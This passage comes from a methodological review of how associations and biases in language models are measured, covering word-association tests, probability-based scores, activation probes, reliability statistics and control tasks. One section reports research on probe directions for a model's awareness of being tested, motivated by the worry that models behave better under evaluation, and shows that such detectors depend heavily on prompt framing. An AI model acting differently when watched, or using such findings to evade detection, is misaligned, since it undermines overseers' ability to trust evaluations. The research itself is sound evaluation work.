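For example, suppose that after the template with "man" the model gives "math" a probability of 0.0006, "algebra" 0.0002, and "poetry" and "art" 0.0001 each. The four add up to 0.001, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The association of "man" with mathematics over the arts is the difference between the two average shares:

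s = (0.6 + 0.2)/2 − (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3

If the shares after "woman" are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the same calculation gives −0.2. With several words for men and several for women, the researcher puts their values of s into WEAT's formula for d. Hodel and colleagues call this version the RPAM Test. To score a single word, they use RPAM Valence, whose attribute lists are 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words.

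Restricting the calculation to the attribute words has a large effect. Hodel and colleagues compared scores from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with people's ratings of how pleasant words are. With one template, the correlation was 0.79 for shares and −0.37 for unadjusted probabilities. With another, it was 0.85 and 0.02. This is probably because some target words make every word on the lists more probable. Unadjusted differences are then larger for those targets, even if the pleasant words' share is no larger after them than after other targets.

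Taking shares also discards the words' overall probability. The four words in the example had a combined probability of one in a thousand, so the model would almost never write any of them at that point. RPAM measures which attribute word the model would favour if it had to use one of them, but a strong preference among improbable words may have little effect on ordinary text.

The maximum value of s also depends on the length of the attribute lists. Because the shares add up to one, s can't exceed 0.5 with two words in each list, or 0.04 with 25. Converting s to d removes this difference in scale, but as in WEAT, d can be large even when the shifts in probability are tiny.

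Some attribute words consist of several tokens, which makes their probability harder to define. RPAM multiplies the first token's share by the average probability of the remaining tokens. That average is never above one, so a word can score lower than a comparable single-token word only because the tokenizer splits it. This affects only about 5% of the WEAT words in GPT-2, but it could matter more for rare surnames or for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces.

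To develop their templates, Hodel and colleagues started from a prompt that had worked well for antonyms, replaced "antonyms" with "associated", and tried variations on GPT-2. They judged the variations by how well the scores matched human ratings and the expected WEAT results, and later used some of the same word lists to validate the finished metric. GPT-2's good results are therefore partly due to this selection. The results for two Mistral models are better evidence because the researchers did not tune the templates on those models.

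All three models gave a positive d on all ten WEAT tests, but the template still affected finer comparisons. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, scores for single words correlated with human ratings at 0.71 under the template for words and 0.56 under the template for longer phrases. For combinations of five words, the correlation was higher under the phrase template (0.77) than under the word template (0.44).

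### Written answers

The LLM Word Association Test of Bai and colleagues is the prompted word-pairing task that gave the invented model its score of 0.71. For Julia and Ben, with words about the home and the office, the formula is:

bias = N(Julia, home)/N(Julia) + N(Ben, office)/N(Ben) − 1

N(Julia, home) is the number of home words that the model pairs with Julia, and N(Julia) is the number of words of either kind that it pairs with her. In one answer that Bai and colleagues print, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

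The preprint is ambiguous about how to compute the score. In one example, Julia receives three of seven wedding words and Ben receives six of seven office words. Bai and colleagues give the result as 0.29, which comes from dividing by seven, the number of words of each kind. Their printed formula instead divides by the number of words each name received, four for Julia and ten for Ben, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35.

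The two calculations agree when each name receives half the words of an evenly split list, as in GPT-4's answer about girls and science. They differ most when a model strongly favours one name. If it writes "Julia" after all fourteen words, dividing by the number of words of each kind gives a score of 0, while the printed formula divides zero by zero. Anyone comparing scores between studies needs to know which calculation the researchers used.

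A single answer yields only a coarse score, so Bai and colleagues averaged the scores from many. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes and eight models, and the average score was above zero for 19 of the stereotypes. They also built a companion test, the LLM Relative Decision Test, which uses decision tasks such as choosing who leads which workshop. The model's decisions serve as a criterion behaviour. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied this test to medicine. In one case, ChatGPT-4o compared how well two patients follow treatment, and gave the positive attribute to John, who is White, and the negative one to Marcus, who is Black.

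*Forced probability assignment* lets a model give a graded answer. In the surname study by Abdullah X, each model split 100 points among possible outcomes twice per surname, once for the prestige of the person's university and once for the type of secondary school they attended. A surname's score is the average number of points given to high-status outcomes, so 70 points for university and 60 for school give a score of 65. The association gap is the average score of the ten elite surnames minus that of the ten common ones.

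Unlike d, this gap is measured in points, so gaps of 6 and 62 mean different things even if both separate the two groups of names perfectly. Despite the method's name, the points are numbers the model writes in its answer, not its next-word probabilities. A model that writes "70" for a person would not necessarily continue a sentence about that person with a prestigious university 70% of the time.

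When the prompt allowed models to decline, Abdullah X counted each refusal as zero high-status points. The gap then rose in three models and fell to one point or less in the other five. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, it rose from 62 points to 80.

*Word association networks* are built from open-ended answers. In *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) gave the models Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku nearly 12,000 cue words and collected the words each model wrote in response. They copied the procedure from an existing study of people, in which participants gave three responses to each cue and each cue came up 100 times.

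In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) turned these answers into association scores. They built a network for each model by linking every cue to its responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses. They removed words missing from a standard dictionary database and responses that a cue had produced only once. Then they simulated spreading activation, the psychological theory that thinking of one concept partly activates its neighbours.

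The simulation starts by giving a quantity of activation to one word, the prime. At each step every word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. Suppose "woman" starts with 100 units and has links of strength 30 to "gentle" and 10 to "strong". After one step "woman" has 50 units, "gentle" has 37.5 and "strong" has 12.5. In the next step "gentle" and "strong" pass on half of theirs, some of it back to "woman". When the simulation ends, the activation of each word measures its association with the prime. ("Activation" here is a quantity in the simulated network and has nothing to do with the activations inside a language model.)

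To measure gender stereotypes, Abramski and colleagues used five pairs of primes, such as "woman" and "man", and 50 adjectives, half stereotypically linked to women and half to men. They first rescaled the activations so that well-connected words would not score highly with every prime. For an adjective linked to women, such as "compassionate", they subtracted its activation under the male prime from its activation under the female one, and for adjectives linked to men they did the reverse. With five pairs of primes, each set of 25 adjectives gave 125 differences, which they summarised as an effect size. The differences are not independent, because the same adjectives recur and all the values come from one network, so the significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

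The same calculation works on people's answers, so models can be compared with people. All three models showed gender stereotypes, but the human network showed the strongest. Earlier work also gives the simulation some support, since it found that activation levels in human networks correlate with how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one.

The comparison still depends on how densely connected each network is. The average word has 26 links in the human network and eight in Haiku's, so activation must often take a longer route in Haiku's network to reach the same adjective. Abramski and colleagues describe their scores as a way to access a model's internal representations, but the scores come entirely from written answers and a simulation outside the model, so this is a prompted measure.

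### Activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for a concept there directly, but they first have to choose a layer, a token and a surrounding text. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tried several options with 5,000 common nouns in eight models. They placed each noun in a question about its meaning, in the instructions for two word association tasks, and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the results across those sentences. If a noun had several tokens, they averaged over them. They also subtracted the average vector of all the nouns, because activations in these models tend to point in similar directions, which makes unrelated words look alike.

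A *difference-of-means direction* is a simple way to find a concept in activations. The researcher runs the model on one set of prompts that evoke the concept and on a comparison set that does not, then subtracts the averages:

v = mean activations on the concept prompts − mean activations on the comparison prompts

The score of a new text is the length of its activations along this direction:

score = (activations · v) / length of v

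The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose prompts about wealthy people have average activations of (3, 1) and prompts about other people have (1, 1). The direction v is the difference between them, (2, 0), which has length 2. If a sentence with an elite surname has activations of (2.5, 4), its score is (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0)/2, or 2.5. A sentence with a common surname and activations of (1.5, 4) scores 1.5. The association score is the difference between these two scores, 1.0. The second entry doesn't affect the scores because both sets of prompts have the same average for it.

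The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts about wealth are also longer or more formal, the direction will partly reflect length or formality. The units are arbitrary. Activations can be much larger in one layer or model than in another, so a difference of 1.0 in one can't be compared directly with a difference of 1.0 in another.

A *trained probe* learns the direction from labelled examples. For a linear probe, the researcher collects activations for texts about rich and poor people and fits a set of weights w and a constant b, so that w · activations + b is positive for the rich and negative for the poor. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights could separate the training examples by memorising their accidental features. The probe's output on sentences that mention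 only a surname serves as an association score. The fitted weights are the ones that best separate the labels, so they may differ from the difference of means when some activation entries are noisy or vary together.

Probes can be nonlinear. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) used small neural networks to probe language models that had processed transcripts of people's choices in psychological experiments. A separate probe for each task predicted scores, such as a participant's preference for risk, from the model's activations. Probes on ordinary language models often did about as well as probes on the specially trained Cross-Centaur model when the transcript and score came from the same task, but did worse when they came from different tasks.

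The preferences in that study belonged to the participants, and the models had only processed text about them. The same caution applies to association scores from probes, because a successful probe shows that information about a concept can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it when it generates an answer.

### How closely answers match activations

Schiekiera and colleagues also compared written answers with activations in the same models, which was not possible when comparing GPT-4 with a separate embedding model. In a forced-choice task, each model received a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. This was repeated until every other noun in the vocabulary had appeared once as a candidate. In a free association task, each model wrote five words in response to each noun, 126 times per noun. The researchers counted two nouns as similar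 in behaviour if the model gave similar answers to both, and as similar internally if the cosine between their activations was high.

Across 500,000 pairs of nouns, internal similarity had a correlation of 0.43 with similarity in the forced-choice task and 0.18 with similarity in free association. These are averages over models, layers and ways of extracting the activations. The average for the forced-choice task was 0.35 when the activations came from web sentences and 0.46 when they came from the task instructions. The best-matching layers were about 72% of the way through the network with web sentences and about 30% with the other prompts.

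The weak result for free association is a reason to doubt that networks built from free-association answers reveal much about a model's internals. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the result to the wide range of possible answers, which leaves two nouns with few responses in common. Spreading activation might recover some of the missing links by following indirect paths, but Schiekiera and colleagues did not test this.

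Even the forced-choice answers provided fairly little information specific to a model. The average internal similarities of the other seven models correlated at 0.74 with those of the model under study, so they predicted its similarities better than its own answers did. Together, the other models and two older sets of word vectors explained an average of 56.9% of the variance in internal similarity, and adding the forced-choice answers raised this by about two percentage points. The study covered common nouns, so answers and internal similarities could agree more or less closely for social groups, where training has often changed how models answer.

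The instruments differ in what they require and in how much they leave to the experimenter:

| Instrument | Access required | Internal or prompted | Unit scored | Choices left to the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Word vectors | Internal | One word (s) or two lists of target words (d) | Word lists, embedding |
| RPAM | Next-word probabilities | Internal | One word or phrase (s) or two lists of targets (d) | Word lists, template, treatment of words with several tokens |
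| LLM Word Association Test | Written answers | Prompted | One answer, usually averaged by stereotype and model | Names, word lists, wording, order, denominator in the formula |
| Forced probability assignment | Written answers | Prompted | One name, or the gap between two groups of names | Outcomes offered, comparison names, whether the model may decline |
| Word association network | Many written answers | Prompted | One pair of prime and target words, or a set of pairs | Cue words, filters, share of activation kept, number of steps, rescaling |
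| Difference-of-means direction | Activations | Internal | One text at one layer | Both sets of prompts, layer, tokens, centring |
| Trained probe | Activations and labelled examples | Internal | One text at one layer | Labels, training texts, layer, tokens, type of probe |

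## Reliability when the measurement is repeated or reworded

People score differently when they retake the implicit association test, partly because they get tired, practise or change strategy. A language model does none of these things, and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations. If the prompt, software and hardware stay the same, a researcher can often get an identical answer every time. A perfect correlation between two such runs does not show that the score is reliable in any useful sense. To test reliability, the researcher has to change something that should not matter and see whether the same differences between scores reappear.

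### What can change between two measurements

Six kinds of change matter for association scores:

1. Numerical rounding can differ between two runs of the same calculation.
2. Sampling can draw a different token from the same probabilities.
3. The researcher can choose other test items, such as other women's names.
4. The researcher can reword the prompt without changing its meaning.
5. The developer can train the model again from a different seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights and usually the order of its training texts.
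6. The developer can replace the model with a new version.

Researchers often try to remove the randomness in sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Lin warns that a retest is still necessary. Rounding and unannounced updates by the provider can still change the answers, and the effect of rewording remains untested. Results at temperature zero may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves for ordinary users, who rarely use that setting.

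Repeated measurements also have to come from separate conversations. If a researcher asks the same question twice in one conversation, the first answer is part of the model's input for the second, and the model may stay consistent with it. Agreement between the two answers would then be like agreement between two halves of one IAT session, which is higher than agreement between sessions.

For a single model, Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or enough to estimate the average within a preset margin. This gives a precise average, but reliability also depends on how much the models' scores differ. Suppose three models have long-run scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and single runs vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.02. Only a fifth of the variance in single-run scores then comes from real differences between the models, even though each model's scores vary little from run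 to run.

Some changes to a measurement alter what is being measured, so averaging over them would be a mistake. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) sort measurement choices into two kinds before analysing any data. A *replicate* is a choice that the reported result does not specify and that could just as well have been made differently, such as the order of the answer options. A *protocol* is a choice that the result does specify, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt. They average over replicates and report each protocol separately.

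In their comparison of two small models on science questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points above Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt had no solved examples, but 16.6 points below it when the prompt had two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides this reversal.

By this rule, prompts that differ only in whether they name Julia or Ben first are replicates. Prompts that differ in whether the model may decline, which Abdullah X varied in the surname study, look more like separate protocols. Averaging over those two prompts would obscure the difference between Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which appeared only when the models could decline.

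### The intraclass correlation

Written as a formula, reliability is a ratio of variances:

reliability = variance of the long-run scores / (variance of the long-run scores + variance of the noise)

The scores belong to units, which are whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, such as words or models. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates this ratio from repeated measurements. In its simplest form, with K measurements of each unit, it is:

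ICC = (B − W) / (B + (K − 1) × W)

W is the average variance among the measurements of a single unit. B is K times the variance of the units' averages.

Suppose a researcher uses two wordings of a prompt to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly a model links each of three occupations with men. Nurse scores 20 and 40, teacher scores 50 both times, and engineer scores 80 and 60. The variances within the occupations are 200, 0 and 200, so their mean, W, is about 133. The occupations' averages are 30, 50 and 70, which have a variance of 400, and B is twice that, or 800. The ICC is (800 − 133)/(800 + 133), or 0.71. About 71% of the variance in scores from one wording therefore reflects differences between occupations that should reappear with another wording, although three occupations give only a rough estimate.

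Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a change that affects every unit equally. If the second wording had added 20 points to each of the three occupations' original scores (20, 50 and 80), the formula above would give 0.80. A version that ignores shared shifts would give 1, because the gaps between occupations stay the same. That version is suitable for ranking occupations, but not for claiming that the model links engineering with men at a strength of 80, since the second wording would give 100.

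An ICC describes a test's reliability only for the kind of units used to calculate it. The 0.71 in the example was calculated across occupations within one model, so the same test could still be useless for telling models apart.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Unreliable measures make real relations look weaker. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

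If an association score has a reliability of 0.5, a measure of biased decisions has a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between them is 0.5, unreliability will lower the observed correlation to about 0.32 on average (0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8)). Unreliability limits the observed correlation even when the true relation is perfect. In Lin's example, the observed correlation between a test with a reliability of 0.40 and a perfectly measured criterion cannot exceed about 0.63.

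To interpret a weak correlation between association scores and decisions, a researcher therefore needs to know how reliable both measures are. Noise in the decisions is as likely to weaken the correlation as noise in the scores. If nearly all models treat the two groups almost equally, most of the remaining variation in their decision gaps may be noise, which no association score could predict.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Errors that affect both can make the correlation too high rather than too low. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association task and the decision task in the same prompt, so a chance effect of wording or sampling that biased the word pairings could also have biased the decision.

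### Running the same measurement again

Rounding errors arise because computers keep only a limited number of digits. When a chip adds thousands of numbers, it rounds along the way, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations on a busy server than on a quiet one.

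Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often changing the batch size or number format changes a probe's classification of a text. The study used 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Some classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified text messages as spam or legitimate. Khatri ran the same texts through each model under the different settings, then compared the probes' classifications text by text.

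When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed between the two runs, compared with 2.8% when they read the twentieth token the model generated. Most of the changes at the twentieth token came from cases where the two runs had generated different text. In those cases, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the generated tokens matched at every position Khatri checked.

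The text changes when two possible next tokens have almost the same probability and a tiny rounding difference reverses their order, so the model continues from different text. In bfloat16, a common format that keeps two or three significant digits, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. By the twentieth token, the two runs differed for 25% of texts. In float32, which keeps about seven digits, the same change altered no generated tokens at the positions checked and none of 201,960 verdicts.

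This suggests that association scores computed from a model's internals on a fixed prompt, such as RPAM and difference-of-means scores, are almost perfectly repeatable. WEAT has almost no variation between runs because its word vectors are fixed. Prompted measures are more likely to vary. In the word-pairing task, for example, a model that writes "Ben" instead of "Julia" after the second word has different text in its context when it pairs the remaining twelve.

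The changes Khatri found went in both directions about equally often, so they largely cancelled out in averages. At the twentieth token, the probes' accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points, even though 2.8% of verdicts changed. An average association score could likewise stay steady while individual answers changed. Those changes would have little effect on a study that uses only the average, but they would add noise to one that correlates scores across individual prompts.

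Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, and most texts lie far from the point where their classification would change. With subtler associations, texts might lie closer to that point. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so we can't tell from the study whether rounding matters more than retraining the probe from another seed.

### Training the model again

The effect of the random seed was easier to study when association research used word embeddings, which take little compute to train and so can be trained many times. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, used three collections of text and two training algorithms. For each combination of text and algorithm, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the seed. They scored how strongly words were associated with men or women, using 23 word pairs such as "father"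 and "mother".

Most ICCs across seeds were above 0.6 for each scoring formula. Scores were less reliable for rare words. With one algorithm trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary had an ICC below 0.50, compared with 0.01% of 10,000 common words. Both shares are very small, but a list of rare surnames could contain some of the affected words.

The choice of formula mattered more than the choice of seed. Du and colleagues compared three formulas: the difference between two cosines, a projection onto the line joining the two gendered words, and a count of male-leaning and female-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours. For most words the formulas had low agreement by the ICC, although their ordinary correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

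These results are compatible because the ICC is stricter than a correlation. It falls when one formula spreads the scores more widely than another, which does not affect a correlation. The ICC for a single word also compares that word's scores across the 23 gendered pairs, and the order of those scores can change even when the ranking of words stays much the same.

A researcher who downloads a finished embedding gets the same scores every time, but those scores still depend on the random seed used in training. Du and colleagues borrow the phrase "fixed randomness" for this. The seed is a source of error if the claim is that training on web text produces a certain association, or that larger models have stronger ones, but not if the claim is about Mistral-7B-Instruct as released, because the seed is part of that model. Retraining a large language model 32 times would be extremely expensive,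 so studies that compare released models usually have one training run of each and cannot estimate this error.

### Why correcting for noise can fail

Researchers can also use Spearman's formula to calculate the true correlation from the observed one. If the observed correlation is 0.32 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the true correlation is 0.32/√(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.5. This works when the reliabilities are known, but researchers have only estimates of them, which can be close to zero or negative. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the corrected correlation is 0.3/√0.01, or 3, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

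Li and Ni found this on a large scale with image classifiers. They took two standard scores of how hard a training image is to learn, averaged each score over two training seeds, and correlated the two within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. The absolute value of the corrected correlation was above 1 in 70 of the classes and about 24,000 in the worst case.

Using separate seeds to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is still infinite, even counting only cases where both estimates are positive. The estimated reliability can always fall just above zero, and dividing by it then gives a huge number.

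Their method corrects a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence ranges. In a simulation with 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, the method made no correction in 87% of runs and was no more accurate than leaving the correlation uncorrected. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

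This is discouraging for comparisons across language models, which often include only about ten, too few to estimate the reliabilities precisely enough for a correction. Comparisons across items are more promising because they can include many more units. Hodel and colleagues, for instance, scored 398 words. But the correction still requires the errors in the two measures to be independent. In the image study, the errors of the two scores from a single training run had a correlation of 0.28, so Li and Ni took the scores from different runs before correcting. Their corrected correlation over all 50,000 images was 0.88, up from 0.64.

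### Matching coordinates across seeds

Internal measures are also hard to compare across training runs, because two runs can store the same information in different coordinates. The third number in one model's activations may correspond to a mixture of several numbers in the other's. Someone who compares the activations entry by entry will then find no agreement, even if the models represent everything in much the same way.

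Li and Ni trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, from three random seeds. They correlated each entry of the activations between the resulting models across images, and the average reliability was 0.003. They then found the rotation or reflection that best matched one model's activations to another's on half of the test images. Applying it to the other half raised the reliability to 0.813. Distances between the activations for pairs of images, which rotations and reflections don't change, had a reliability of 0.823 without any matching.

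Cosines are also unaffected by rotation, so a WEAT score does not need this step. A difference-of-means direction does not need it either, if the researcher recomputes the direction in each model. A direction taken from one training run and applied unchanged to another could fail just because the coordinates differ. ResNet-18 is a small image model, so the problem could be much larger or smaller in language models.

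### Rewording the prompt

Prompt wording is the easiest thing to vary when testing a language model, and it often has large effects. Studies that Lin reviews found that changes such as extra spaces or a different order of examples could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Personality profiles changed when the answer options had numbers instead of letters.

However, some comparisons between models hold when the prompt is reworded. Li and Ni gave 15 models the same science questions in four wordings and four orders of the answer options, and averaged each model's results over all sixteen versions. In 93 of the 105 pairs of models, one model was clearly ahead both with and without solved examples in the prompt. When they later wrote four new wordings, only one of those 93 results reversed. The models differed greatly in size and ability, which made their averages easier to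 tell apart. A single version of the prompt was much less reliable for measuring which questions were hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model.

Internal measures also depend on wording, because the researcher has to evoke a concept before computing a direction for it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested this with directions for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that it is being tested. Researchers want to detect this because tests would be misleading if a model behaved better during them. They usually compute a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use.

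Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use. In one test framing, human supervisors are watching the session live, and in one ordinary framing, a person going about their day is chatting privately with the model. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gave 36 pairs. Noël used the same task texts in every framing, so only the framing varied.

Across ten models in four families, two directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the task texts were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Directions built from different pairs were still clearly related, because unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Noël estimates that 27% of the variation in the directions was common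 to all the framings, and that nearly all the rest was specific to the test framing or the ordinary-use framing.

The task texts made so little difference partly because of how Noël built the prompts. In a set that another researcher, Manek, released, the texts varied in form, and a direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set. Researchers using prompts like these need many items as well as many framings.

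### When the framing changes which model scores highest

The framings also changed the comparison between models. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated tests from ordinary requests in 400 other labelled texts. The score uses the probability that a randomly chosen test lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen ordinary request, where 0.5 is chance. A model's score is the largest difference between this probability and 0.5 in any layer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

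The results below are for four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, from half a billion to seven billion parameters. All three rows use the framing about live supervisors, and only the ordinary-use framing differs:

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
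| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using the third would conclude that the smallest model is the most aware. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the direction of this trend, and both their correlations fall within the range Noël found.

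A correlation across four models is normally too noisy to trust, so Noël recalculated each trend separately on two halves of the 400 texts. The 36 slopes from one half correlated with those from the other at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the halved number of texts. The conflicting trends for the different framings are therefore largely repeatable.

### Separating the sources of variation

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory* in 1972 for psychological tests in which several things vary at once. They called each feature of a measurement that could have been chosen differently a *facet*. The theory is used to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each facet and from combinations of facets. In Noël's main analysis, the models are the units, and the facets are the framing and the scoring texts, which Noël divided into four blocks.

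Only 0.8% of the variance in scores belonged to the model. Most of the rest, according to Noël, lay in the interaction between model and framing, where one framing favours one model and another framing favours a different one. This changes the ranking of the models, whereas a framing that raised or lowered all their scores together would not. The *generalizability coefficient* counts only interactions with the model as error:

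coefficient = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction between model and framing, I is the variance from the interaction between model and block of texts, and R is the remaining variance. The number of framings is k, and the number of blocks is n. The coefficient has the same meaning as a reliability, and 0.80 is a common target. Noël found a coefficient of 0.018 for the usual practice of using one framing and one sample of texts.

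The published results allow approximate values to be worked out for the terms. If M is 1, F is about 46 and I is about 3.4. With one framing and an unlimited number of texts, the terms for I and R disappear:

coefficient = 1 / (1 + 46) = 0.021

With unlimited framings and the four blocks of texts, the terms for F and R disappear instead:

coefficient = 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54

Noël gives these limits as 0.021 and 0.541. Collecting thousands more texts will barely improve an unreliable score's reliability. Adding framings improves it a great deal, but slowly. By the same arithmetic, ten framings and four blocks give a coefficient of at most 0.16, and even unlimited framings cannot raise it to 0.80 unless the researcher also adds texts.

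Kendall's W, a simpler statistic, supports the same conclusion. It measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Across the 36 pairs of framings, W for the ranking of the four models was 0.07.

The 36 pairs also provide less information than 36 independent framings would, because they reuse the same six test framings and six ordinary ones. Accounting for this reuse gives a coefficient of 0.257 for the average over the full design. Treating the pairs as independent more than doubles the coefficient. An association study could have the same problem if it combines a few names with a few sentence templates and counts every combination as a new item.

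### How far the coefficients carry over

The 0.8% and the 0.018 come from only four models, all of them versions of Qwen2.5. Noël later repeated the analysis on two more families:

| Family | Sizes compared | Variance due to the model | Coefficient with one framing | F divided by I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

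The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is slightly lower here because Noël recalculated it to make the three families comparable. In every family, the interaction between model and framing was larger than both the variance between models and the interaction between model and texts. Trends with model size also went in both directions in every family. But the amounts differ widely between families. For OLMo-2, Noël calculates that about ten framings would be enough to reach a coefficient of 0.80.

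Some of this spread is probably chance, since a variance estimated from four or six models is very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), for example, examined whether differences in measured safety between five models would hold up with a different benchmark or a different scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the measurement could be useless or good.

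A coefficient can also rise without any improvement in measurement. With seven models from three families, Noël found a coefficient of 0.00002 for comparing families on a single framing. Adding three models from a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. All the SmolLM2 models have under two billion parameters, so the apparent difference between families was partly a difference in size. Noël does not count the 0.640 as a reliability. Including a few weak models that barely follow the instructions could have the same effect in a study of association scores.

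Details that papers seldom report also affect the results. Noël wrote twelve versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed, for example, in which layers and tokens they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, a change in the invisible characters that mark line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

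Noël's probes concern awareness of being tested, and directions for social concepts may be more or less sensitive to framing. The method of construction is the same, though, and leaves the same freedom. A researcher who wants a direction for wealth could write prompts about inheritance, high salaries or private schools, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. Computing the direction from several of these and comparing the cosines would be cheap. (Noël's separate finding, that surface wording alone can produce high scores, concerns validity.)

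Many association studies want to know which items score highest within each model, and this calls for a different unit. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) proposes a suitable calculation for studies of what models prefer. It treats each model's pattern of preferences across outcomes as the thing to measure, and asks how much of that pattern changes with the instrument:

dependence = model–instrument–outcome variance / (model–instrument–outcome variance + model–outcome variance)

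For association scores, the outcomes could be occupations and the instruments could be different wordings of the prompt. Suppose that with one wording, model A links women more strongly with nursing than with teaching and model B does the opposite, and that a second wording reverses both patterns. Each wording could give the same result every time, but the ratio would be close to 1 because neither model's pattern stays the same across wordings.

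## Whether the score measures the association it names

A score can be reliable because the same error recurs every time. Suppose a researcher scores how strongly a model links each surname with wealth, and the variance between the scores is 100 units. The link with wealth accounts for 30 units, the rarity of the surnames for 50 and noise for 20. The link and the rarity will be the same in the next test, so 80 of the 100 units will recur and the reliability is 0.80. But the score reflects rarity more than the link with wealth. Averaging many repetitions removes the noise, but rarity still accounts for 50 of the remaining 80 units.

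Researchers can check whether a score measures the association it names by building a control that lacks the concept, or by comparing the score with other measures of the same concept or with people's associations.

### Control tasks for probes

A trained probe can be accurate because it has memorised its training labels, even if the activations contain little about the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might become a verb, and it would keep that tag in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only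 by memorising which tag belongs to which word. The gap between the two results is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could do almost as well on arbitrary tags.

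Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps with memorising.

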